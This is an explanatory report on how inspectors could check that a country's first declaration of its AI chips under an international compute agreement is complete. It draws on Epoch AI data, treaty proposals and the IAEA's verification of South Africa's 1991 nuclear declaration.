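# Checking whether a country's first declaration of its AI chips is complete

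## What it means for a declaration of AI chips to be complete

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models run on. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Leading AI developers use hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and a handful of companies design most of them, so they are one of the few inputs to AI that a government can physically count.

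For that reason, an international agreement to limit or monitor AI computing would probably begin with each state submitting a baseline declaration, its first list of the accelerators it holds, as of a fixed reference date. An inspectorate, which could be an international body or officials of the other party, would then check the declaration.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give one reason for wanting such a list. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a run takes) and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Because the parties would not trust each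 other, the coalition would check compliance by finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and monitoring how their owners use them. Mandatory reporting is one way to find existing chips, along with supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers.

Others have reached similar designs from different starting points. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. Two of the seven are Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Both examine how parties could verify a limit on computing once they had agreed on one, but neither sets a limit.

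These designs are still proposals. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 comparison covered proposals rather than treaties.

### Counting unlike chips

The number of AI chips a country has is a poor measure of its computing power, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Computing power is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a site with 1,000 H100s and 1,000 TPUv7s has 2,000 chips and about 3,300 H100e.

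The choice of unit can change a country's apparent position a good deal. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. The report attributes the gap to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips.

Epoch acknowledges that H100e is still based on specification sheets. On Epoch's newer index of how many requests a chip can serve at once in long agentic tasks, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its H200, a much wider lead than in peak 8-bit operations. But the Russian press account *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) notes that in a check with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached about half the throughput the index predicts. Two declarations with the same H100e total can therefore describe fleets that differ considerably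 in usefulness, so inspectors need the number of each chip model as well as the total.

### The size of the world stock

Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if installation lags sale by one quarter. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, which the Russian account dates from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. If growth was even over that year, the 20 million had become roughly 32 million by mid-2026. The 32 million is calculated from these figures and is not an estimate Epoch has published.

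Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This helps an inspectorate in the United States, because the records of five companies would cover most of the computing power there is to find.

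Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch total of 20.2 million and find that 15.7 million have a named corporate owner. (They write "chips", but the figures match Epoch's totals in H100e.) Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for.

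The unexplained million may reflect errors in the estimates rather than hidden chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's TPUs alone, the interval it thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value, runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, which is wider than the whole unexplained remainder. In April 2026 Epoch also removed about 1 million H100e, some 5% of its total, after finding that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Public estimates are good enough to show who holds most of the world's accelerators, but not yet precise enough to show that a particular million is missing.

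### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors have long judged whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists exists and is as described, and whether it is complete, meaning that nothing that belongs on it is missing. The same two criteria apply to a declaration of chips.

Suppose a state declares a single site with 1,000 accelerators. Inspectors count 1,000 there and match the serial numbers to the list, so the declaration is correct. But the state also has 400 accelerators at an undeclared site in another city. The declaration is incomplete because it omits 29% of the state's 1,400 chips, and repeated inspections of the first site would not reveal them.

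Inspectors can settle whether a declaration is correct by visiting the places it lists. Completeness is a claim about every other place in the country, and nobody can visit all of those. Inspectors can instead use other evidence, such as sales records, company accounts or electricity use, to estimate how many accelerators they would expect the state to have. This estimate is called the expected stock, and it is always a range. A cross-check compares the declaration with evidence that the declaring authority did not compile for the declaration. A discrepancy is a difference between the two that nobody has yet explained.

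Matching totals can also mislead. Suppose the same state lists 1,400 accelerators at the first site, which holds only 1,000. Its declaration matches the stock expected from sales records, and only a physical count reveals that the other 400 are somewhere else. A completeness check is therefore of little use until someone has checked that the declared entries are correct.

None of this requires a dishonest government. Several ordinary confusions produce the same gap:

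- Some chips have been delivered but not installed. On Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, a ministry that asked operators only for running machines would have left out a fifth of everything sold.
- Owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025 while owning very little of that hardware. If the developer and its cloud provider both report the chips, the total is too high, and if each leaves them to the other, they vanish.
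- Ownership itself can be shared. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that data-center developers or outside investors may own part of the computing it credits to a technology company.
- Dates slip. A stock that grows 2.6-fold in a year grows about 8% a month, so a state that mixes June figures with July figures can be 8% out with nothing hidden.

A list is complete only relative to a rule about what belongs on it, and China is again an example of how much the rule matters. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch estimate that left out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Drawing on Epoch's work on chip imports, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China. The two estimates use different methods and periods, so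 the difference in definition doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a state could declare every chip its companies own and leave out many of the chips on its territory, or the reverse.

### Why the first declaration is the hard one

Every declaration after the baseline comes with a built-in test:

*stock now = stock at the last declaration + chips acquired − chips scrapped, sold or sent abroad*

The state with 1,000 declared accelerators and 400 undeclared ones might buy 300 and scrap 100 over the next year, then report 1,200. The inspectors see invoices for 300 and watch the destruction of 100, so they calculate 1,000 + 300 − 100 = 1,200, which matches the report. The true figure is 1,600. The same happens every year after that, because the opening and closing figures are both 400 too low. However carefully the inspectors check later declarations, they won't find the omission, and each match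 may make them more confident in a false baseline.

By contrast, a state might declare all its chips at the baseline and then try to hide 100 of its 300 new ones. The vendor's records would show 300 sold, but the declaration would rise by only 200, not counting scrapped chips. The discrepancy of 100 could be traced to a seller, a date and probably a shipping address.

Inspectors cannot check the baseline against an earlier declaration, so they have to reconstruct everything the state acquired before the reference date and everything it has since lost. The International Atomic Energy Agency had to do this when South Africa made its first nuclear declaration in 1991. Inspectors of AI chips would have the advantage of a short history. If the world stock of these chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, more than 60% of it was under a year old at the end of that year. Most of the invoices,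 customs forms and sales staff would still be available. The advantage is smaller for a country that has bought through smugglers, because those purchases leave the fewest records and may also be the ones its government most wants to omit.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same view through a different argument. They divide verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from leaving the monitored system, and finding existing chips outside it. Most existing chips would enter the system through declarations when the agreement starts. They argue that if the second task succeeds, the third has to be done only once, at entry, because no new chips can join the hidden stock.

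They think tracking new chips is technically feasible, since TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need and only three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. But they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. If tracking misses some chips, every later declaration would have some of the baseline's weakness, because new omissions would add to the original one.

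A hidden stock too small to matter at signing could matter a few years later, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same hardware. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10²⁴ limit to become more capable over time, perhaps much more. A baseline omission does fade somewhat with time. If the state in the example were free to grow its total stock 2.6-fold in a year, its 400 hidden chips would fall from 29% of the total to 11%, but an agreement that caps stocks would stop most of that dilution. The hidden chips would also eventually wear out, but that takes years.

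This is also why Koopmanschap and Barten single out hidden capacity as the part of verification most likely to fail. As the amount of computing needed for a dangerous system falls, an agreement has to cover smaller holdings, and the buildings that house them look ordinary. They judge that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody deliberately conceals them. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter, forbidding any concentration above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of H100s at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. Split into groups of 16, the 3.36 million H100e that Epoch could not assign to a large named owner or to China would make 210,000 clusters. That split is hypothetical, but a country that claims its declaration is complete at that threshold is making a claim about holdings that small.

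Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on supervising known chips than on finding unknown ones. Their own figure of 10,000 is based on a single piece of open research, and they acknowledge that more effort or intelligence agencies' methods might find smaller sites.

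## How the IAEA checked South Africa's 1991 declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to make them. Each country signs a safeguards agreement, declares its material and lets inspectors count and measure it. South Africa did this in 1991, after running a uranium enrichment plant for some fifteen years without inspection. VERTIC, a British treaty verification organisation, describes the case as the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an uninspected enrichment programme had produced (VERTIC 2021). The case is also the closest precedent for checking a first declaration of AI chips.

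### The declaration and the request to test it

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. On 30 October it sent the IAEA its initial report, a list of the nuclear material it had held on 30 September. The initial report corresponds to a baseline declaration of chips, and 30 September to the declaration's reference date.

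Other governments had long suspected South Africa of having a nuclear weapons programme. In the CIA's *South Africa* (1991), a note dated 11 July, analysts guessed that South Africa had not yet decided whether to declare all of its highly enriched uranium (HEU). HEU is uranium in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. The analysts thought South Africa would be reluctant to declare any HEU it had already made into weapon parts.

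The IAEA's member states shared the doubt. At their General Conference in September, weeks before the list arrived, they asked the Director General, Hans Blix, to verify that it was complete. In November he appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. According to the team's first report, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team met officials of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna between December 1991 and August 1992.

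The IAEA split the work much as chip inspectors would have to. Its ordinary inspectors measured the declared uranium to see whether the list was correct, while a senior team checked whether anything was missing from it.

### Fifteen years of paper

The AEC, a state corporation, had made its HEU at a single plant, the Pilot Enrichment Plant at Pelindaba near Pretoria, which it closed in February 1990. It first offered the team that plant's operating records. The team welcomed them but wanted more, and the AEC agreed to add:

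- the plant's accounting records and its electricity consumption
- the records of a second, larger plant that made low-enriched uranium for power stations
- a history of all the nuclear material that had moved between plants or come from abroad
- the AEC's own yearly figures for material it could not account for

Safeguards agreements require countries to keep such records for only five years. Many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s, and the IAEA team called it fortunate that nobody had thrown them away. One of the inspectors, identified only as Demetrius, later said that the old records were the only reason anyone could assess completeness. His account is in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations that the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) recorded with former inspectors.

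The team could not read everything, so it checked records at random for consistency and closely studied the periods when production had risen or fallen. Records from those periods are hard to fake because when an enrichment plant slows down, its electricity use, the number of stages running, the uranium going in and the uranium coming out should all change together. A forger would have to adjust every set of records to match. Rich, the inspector who led this part of the work, recalls recreating fifteen years of operations with hand calculators.

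South Africa had written all of these records itself, so the IAEA also tested whether they were genuine. The South Africans would not let the records leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take samples. The IAEA gave the samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink. Demetrius remembers a meeting in Vienna where the agencies all reported the same, correct dates, and says the IAEA had never checked the authenticity of records before. Rich says he had not doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of the individual people who filled them in.

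South Africa's enrichment method used a great deal of electricity, so power consumption is a useful check on output. But the electricity data began only in 1980, and the plant had made its first HEU between January 1978 and August 1979, when a chemical reaction between the uranium gas and its hydrogen carrier gas forced a shutdown. For that first run, which supplied the uranium for South Africa's first nuclear device, the team had to rely on other operating records.

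### The uranium-235 balance

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant splits it into a small stream richer in uranium-235 and a much larger stream of depleted uranium, which has less of it. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the two sides have to match:

*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses and residue in the plant*

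If an operator has hidden some of the product, the uranium-235 in the declared product and the depleted uranium adds up to less than the amount that entered the plant. A hypothetical plant shows why this check is harder to use than it looks. Suppose it takes in 200 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain 1,422 kg of uranium-235, and declares 500 kg of HEU enriched to 90%, which contain 450 kg. If the plant has lost nothing, the other 972 kg must be in the depleted uranium. Inspectors measure the depleted uranium and find only 923 kg of uranium-235 in it.

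The missing 49 kg of uranium-235 could be in about 54 kg of hidden HEU, or it could reflect a 5% error in measuring the depleted uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so a 5% measurement error could conceal enough for nearly two bombs.

South Africa's plant had this weakness. Stumpf, the head of the AEC, explained at a conference that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 than all the HEU did (Stumpf 1995). Because the depleted uranium was worth little, the AEC had not mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analysed them accurately enough for safeguards, though it had measured the valuable HEU to the standards of the time.

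The other terms were uncertain too. The plant managers had lacked instruments to measure the uranium lodged inside the equipment and had been unwilling to stop production to drain it, so the team set aside the AEC's yearly figures for unaccounted material. Some uranium had also ended up in waste. Demetrius describes thousands of waste drums on a hillside, with cobras among them. The inspectors tried to sample the drums at random, but this was difficult to do properly because drums such as the last one in the last row were hard to reach.

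The balances the team calculated for the Pilot Enrichment Plant and the second plant did not close. The IAEA called both gaps "apparent discrepancies", tentatively attributed them to the poor measurements, and did not publish their size.

The balance also misses production that is left entirely off the books, however accurate the measurements. Suppose the invented plant had secretly taken in another 40 tonnes of natural uranium and made another 100 kg of HEU. If the operator leaves the extra feed, HEU and depleted uranium out of the records, the balance still closes. Inspectors therefore need independent evidence of what went in, and the IAEA had less of it than it wanted. South Africa had imported natural uranium for the plant until 1979, but the AEC withheld the shipping papers for this and other imports to protect its suppliers. South Africa also mined uranium, and the safeguards agreement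 did not require it to list uranium at that early stage of processing.

A second calculation helped to cover this gap. A plant with known equipment, running for a known number of hours, can do only so much enrichment, however much uranium its owner has bought. Producing the hidden 100 kg would have taken about 20% more work from the invented plant, which its operating records would have to show. The calculation fails if the operator starts from uranium that somebody else has partly enriched, because the plant then does less work for each kilogram of HEU. South Africa had imported low-enriched uranium in 1981, outside safeguards. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that the AEC had fed this uranium into either enrichment plant.

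### What the inspectors found in 1992

The team also visited some places that South Africa had not suggested. It chose one location next to the Pelindaba site and another at Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. Inspectors took environmental samples at Pelindaba and Vastrap to look for particles that nuclear work leaves behind.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported that the team "found no evidence" that the inventory of nuclear material in the initial report was incomplete. It said the same of the list of facilities, and added that it had no other information suggesting undeclared sites or material. The strength of these findings as evidence depends on how likely the team's search was to find something. The IAEA qualified the finding on material by mentioning the difficulty of evaluating fifteen years of old data and the quality of the AEC's accounts.

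South Africa's 1991 declaration did not mention nuclear weapons. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and then dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made the highly enriched uranium core for a seventh.

Several passages of the 1992 report read differently after the disclosure. At Vastrap the team had seen a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor, which its hosts described as a store and workshop. The team reported no evidence that anyone had used the site to test nuclear explosives. South Africa had indeed never exploded a device there, but it had dug two shafts for that purpose in the 1970s. Stumpf later mentioned that South Africa put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987, which was very probably the building the inspectors had visited.

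The AEC had told the team about an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mosselbay, and the team did not visit the site because nobody had built anything there. The team's second report, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), describes the planned reactor as one that could have produced plutonium and tritium for weapons. The 1992 report did not mention the Circle, the factory where the state arms company Armscor had made most of the bombs.

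None of this made South Africa's declaration legally incomplete, because the country had to declare its highly enriched uranium but not why it had made it. Stumpf argued that the treaty applies only from the date a country joins, and that the General Conference had asked about material and facilities rather than past programmes. Armscor had decontaminated the Circle and moved its uranium out before the safeguards agreement took effect.

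The amount of HEU was a strong hint. Demetrius recalled long afterwards that the inspectors already knew South Africa had far more than its research reactor could need, and that they would have had to say so themselves if de Klerk had not made his announcement. The 1992 report contains no such warning. The public could not make this comparison because the amount was secret. It was still secret in 2019, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which reports that experts put the declared stock at about 800 kg.

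### How the balance closed

Between the two reports, the team made four more visits, partly to investigate the discrepancy at the Pilot Enrichment Plant. It reviewed the records of particular production runs and shutdowns and questioned AEC officials about them. The AEC supplied copies of several thousand documents, including technical reports on chemical losses that had reduced the plant's output and were peculiar to its gas mixture and building materials.

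By September 1993 the discrepancy had shrunk substantially. The IAEA now judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent with the uranium that had gone into the plant, and that the HEU the plant could have made matched the HEU South Africa had declared. These conclusions are stronger than the 1992 statement because they compare the declaration with an expected stock. They still leave a margin, which the IAEA again did not publish.

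After de Klerk's announcement, the team could also check the weapons programme's accounts. Inspectors compared Armscor's records of HEU received and returned with the AEC's records of the same transfers. This was a useful cross-check because each organisation had kept its own records, although both belonged to the same state. The team could not do the same for natural and depleted uranium, because neither organisation had recorded how much of it went into the weapons programme. Both regarded it as ordinary metal.

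Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, gives a different explanation for why the figures came to agree. In the summary of his chapter for the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), he writes that the IAEA could match capacity to the declaration "as a result of tallying up prior unreported HEUs" from the weapons. This seems to mean that South Africa left the weapons HEU off its 1991 list and the inspectors added it later.

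The IAEA's 1993 report contradicts that reading. By 6 September 1991 South Africa had removed all the HEU from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the AEC. The team's audit found that this HEU was under safeguards when the agreement took effect ten days later. The 1993 comparison also used the amounts in the initial report, and it would have failed if that report had omitted the uranium from six bombs. Heinonen may have meant that South Africa had not reported what the HEU had been *for*, which is true.

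Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer and the only member of the 1993 team with clearance to study the bomb designs, supports the IAEA's version in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). He writes that South Africa declared all its HEU and had no duty to say where it came from.

### From 1993 to the full conclusion

The September 1993 report ended the special investigation, which Stumpf says had taken 21 months. The discrepancy at the second enrichment plant was still unresolved then, and the IAEA had given it lower priority because that plant made only low-enriched uranium. According to a 1994 account from the Institute for Science and International Security, the African National Congress, which came to power that year, had welcomed the disclosure but kept asking questions about the programme.

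The IAEA did not draw its full conclusion for South Africa, that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, until its statement for 2010. It draws this conclusion only where it finds neither diversion of declared material nor any sign of undeclared material or activities. The country must also have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information, which South Africa did in 2002. The IAEA took almost two decades to go from saying it had "found no evidence" that the declaration was incomplete to making a positive statement about the whole country, partly because it had no such protocol to offer until 1997.

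Kelley (2023) notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that inspectors were still measuring the contents of some HEU waste in 2012. He regards this as an accounting problem rather than a sign that South Africa might revive its weapons.

The IAEA looked after its own evidence badly. It kept the detailed records of the weapons visits in Vienna, shared them with no member state and lost most of them when offices moved and staff retired. Staff found some in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them before anyone had saved copies. South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents much earlier, in the week before de Klerk's speech. The IAEA recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining archive after three months, so that nobody could use it to rebuild the bombs. Demetrius remembers trucks taking the papers into the desert to be burned. There were good reasons to destroy bomb designs,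 but without these records later analysts cannot repeat the check.

### The phrase "correctness and completeness"

The phrase "correctness and completeness", which inspectors now use, dates from this period. Before 1991 the IAEA had concentrated on material that countries declared, and so had missed a secret programme in Iraq. In the PNNL conversations, a participant named Laura recalls settling on the phrase in Blix's offices, after a debate about whether correctness already implied completeness.

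They decided it did not. They defined completeness to mean that a country had diverted none of its declared material and had no undeclared material or activities. Laura gives no date for the discussion, but the General Conference used the word "completeness" about South Africa in September 1991, so the officials may have been defining a word that governments had given them.

The IAEA's definition of completeness covers activities as well as objects. Similarly, Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats a declaration as complete only if it omits no large cluster of chips and no large-scale use of one. South Africa's declaration listed all its HEU but revealed nothing about the bombs the HEU had come from. A state could also list all its AI chips without mentioning a model it had trained on them.

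### What carries over to chips

Writers on AI agreements often take the IAEA as their model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it a frequent reference point and says governments could use physical inspection now, though it is too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. The South African case supports the general method, but some of its details apply to AI chips better than others.

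Chips are easier to count than uranium, which can be gas, metal, fuel or residue stuck in a pipe, and which inspectors can only measure with some error. Accelerators are separate objects, and vendors number them. If sellers' records list 10,000 and a state can account for 9,600, measurement error of this kind can't explain the gap. The cause may still be innocent, such as a late delivery or a batch that the state scrapped without recording it. But inspectors can ask about each of the 400 missing serial numbers, which they could not do for individual grams of the AEC's uranium-235.

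South Africa kept good records of HEU because it was valuable and poor records of depleted uranium because it was not, and the poor records prevented the uranium balance from closing. Chip accounts may well have the same weakness. Companies probably track new racks of accelerators closely and written-off ones much less closely, so discrepancies in a chip declaration are likely to be concentrated in retired and resold hardware. A state that wanted to hide working chips could pass them off as scrap.

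South Africa enriched its own uranium, so the IAEA's main evidence was the operator's books, and it had to resort to dating the ink. The greatest advantage in checking AI chips is that most countries buy them from foreign companies, which have their own copies of the invoices. Those copies matter even more because most company records are now digital and have no ink to date.

For the same reason, chip inspectors could not accept the concession that the IAEA made over shipping papers. South Africa had been under international sanctions, and naming its suppliers could have exposed them. In 1993 it again put foreign suppliers off limits, this time for the weapons programme. Kelley thought the restriction reasonable and did not believe it had hindered the inspectors. A country that has bought chips in breach of export controls would have the same motive for secrecy, but the supplier's name may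 be the only lead to the missing chips.

The IAEA could manage without the shipping papers because the plant limited how much HEU could exist. By contrast, a country can buy chips from many sellers and through other countries, and no machine inside its borders limits how many it can have. Electricity limits how many accelerators a known site can run, but not how many chips are in storage. World production is limited, but inspectors can't tell from that limit which country the chips ended up in. The closest parallel is a state that makes its own accelerators, because inspectors could study its factories much as the IAEA studied the Pilot Enrichment Plant.

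Chips also leave no radioactive trace. In 1993 IAEA inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium on a South African firing site and traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium. If a state moves 1,000 accelerators out of a building, a swab of the floor will not reveal that they were ever there. This would matter more where inspectors had to work without the owner's help than in a cooperative country like South Africa, where, Kelley writes, environmental sampling played almost no part.

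A growing stock would be a further problem for checking AI chips. South Africa had closed its HEU plant before inspectors arrived, so the stock they were checking did not grow. If AI computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow about fivefold in 21 months, and by the time inspectors reached a verdict, the baseline would cover less than a fifth of the total. An agreement that froze purchases would avoid this problem. Otherwise, inspectors would need to start tracking new chips on the reference date, before they had verified the baseline.

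The hardest condition to reproduce is South Africa's openness. In both reports, the IAEA thanked the authorities for their cooperation, and it visited every place it asked to see. Stumpf described the government's invitation as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The government had already given up its weapons, expected to lose power soon and wanted other countries to believe what it said. A state that still depends on its accelerators, and is declaring them to a rival, has much less reason to be so open. Even South Africa kept its weapons programme secret for the first sixteen months of inspections, and Stumpf thought that the pressure of the completeness investigation could, in other circumstances, have derailed the whole process.

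## What to require in the declaration

Country X, an invented state, tells the inspectorate that it held 1,000,000 H100e on 31 December, 850,000 at 40 large sites and 150,000 at smaller ones. Inspectors can do little with a statement that short. If their own estimate were 1,100,000, they would not know where to look for the other 100,000, or whether Country X had just counted differently. The inspectorate should therefore first ask for a declaration detailed enough that outside evidence could prove it wrong.

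The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a useful starting point because its terms are exact. It requires each party to give a technical body a register of its "covered chip clusters", listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist.

| Subject | Term in the draft |
|---|---|
| Smallest holding on the register | More than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory |
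| First register | Within 120 days of entry into force |
| Updates | At least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval before the move |
| Broken or surplus chips | Count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction |
| Questions from another party | Acknowledgment within 36 hours, clarification within 5 days |
| Visits to suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 visits a year in any one country |

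The draft sets no reference date, and its register doesn't list the chips' owners or the state's history of buying and disposing of chips. A completeness check also needs all three.

### Date, sites and owners

At the world's recent growth rate, a state's stock of AI chips would rise 37% during the draft's 120-day period. The declaration should therefore state holdings at one moment, such as midnight on 31 December, when many companies already count their assets. The choice of date also affects how easily a state can move chips elsewhere beforehand.

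For each site, inspectors need an address, an operator and a chip count. Outsiders know much less about where chips are than about who bought them. Epoch AI could name an owner for most of the world's computing power, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of it. A list of sites could also help an attacker choose targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and see an advantage in gathering chips into known places where other states could disable them more easily. As a precedent for protecting such a list, they cite the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

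The site operator should report the chips, so that each chip appears only once. The entry should also name the owner, because inspectors will want to see the owner's accounts. Naming the main user would help inspectors follow rented capacity, but cloud companies treat customer lists as secret, so an inspectorate might settle for seeing those names on request.

Some chips are not in anyone's data center on the reference date:

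- **In storage.** The draft's definition takes in any set of chips in one place, so it appears to cover boxed chips in a warehouse. The form should still ask about them separately.
- **In transit.** A shipment at sea on 31 December can drop off the lists of both countries. One solution is for the buyer's state to declare it, with the number of the carrier's document.
- **Abroad.** The draft makes each party responsible for chips within its jurisdiction. If a company from Country X keeps chips in a state outside the agreement, no party declares them. Country X could list them on a separate schedule and leave them out of its total, so that nobody counts them twice. It may have little legal power over foreign subsidiaries, though, and this schedule would probably be the least reliable part of the declaration.

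A government also has to find out what chips its companies hold before it can declare them. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, urged the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, to set up a registry of large collections of chips in the United States. It wanted the standards for checking the registry to become more direct over time.

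### Models, counts and serial numbers

The state should report the number of chips of each model and leave the conversion into H100e to the inspectorate. The draft defines an H100e by 16-bit operations and Epoch by 8-bit ones, so the two definitions can give different values for the same chip. The draft's memory limit also catches some holdings that its speed limit would miss. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the 1,280 GB limit.

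Whether to require a serial number for every chip is less obvious. Totals by site are quicker to compile and reveal less about suppliers. But a state that reports only totals could show inspectors the same 1,000 chips at two sites in different weeks. A list of serial numbers also lets inspectors check a sample. If 500 of the 10,000 chips a site lists are dummies, inspectors who ask to see 60 chosen at random from the list have about a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They can also pick chips on the floor and look for them on the list, which may expose chips the operator left off.

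Serial numbers are of little use if inspectors check only the stickers, which can be put on fake equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends testing that the equipment works, looking for tampered labels and checking the identity of everyone who accompanies the inspectors.

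The stronger objection to serial lists is political. A serial number can lead back to the dealer who sold the chip, so a state that has bought smuggled chips would prefer to give totals. It might offer to keep the list sealed and open single entries when inspectors visit. Inspectors could then check that declared chips exist, but they could not compare the whole list with sellers' records to find chips missing from it. To check completeness, the inspectorate should insist on the full list and offer strict confidentiality in return.

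### The history of purchases and disposals

The state should also explain how it came to hold what it declares, as South Africa did for its nuclear material. It would list its opening stock and every later purchase and disposal, so inspectors can compare the entries with sellers' records line by line. If an operator that started with no chips reports buying 5,000, scrapping 300 and reselling 700, it should hold 4,000. If it declares 3,600, inspectors can ask about the other 400 before consulting anyone else. Each disposal needs evidence, such as a buyer's name or a destruction certificate, because inventing disposals is an easy way to make the totals match.

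How far back the history should go depends on the size of the opening stock, the chips the state already held when the history begins, because that figure is unverified. If a state's stock had grown 2.6-fold every year to reach 1,000,000 H100e, it would have been about 148,000 two years earlier and 22,000 four years earlier. A two-year history would therefore leave 15% of the declared total supported only by the state's own statement, and a four-year history about 2%. But older records are patchier because resellers close and companies merge, and a clerk's mistake from five years ago looks the same as a concealed purchase. Scher and colleagues want manufacturers' and distributors' sales records for "the previous few years", but don't specify how many. A reasonable compromise is to ask for every transaction over the last four years and yearly totals by model before that.

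### How small a holding to report

A high threshold spares universities and small companies, and keeps the list short enough to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals only with uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. A lower threshold would help guard against small sites working together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run. They expect a state breaking a ban to spread its chips out this way, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

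The draft's threshold of 16 H100e follows from its limits on training. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues add that very few individuals own that many. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore have to be registered. Smaller holdings need not be registered unless their owners combine them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

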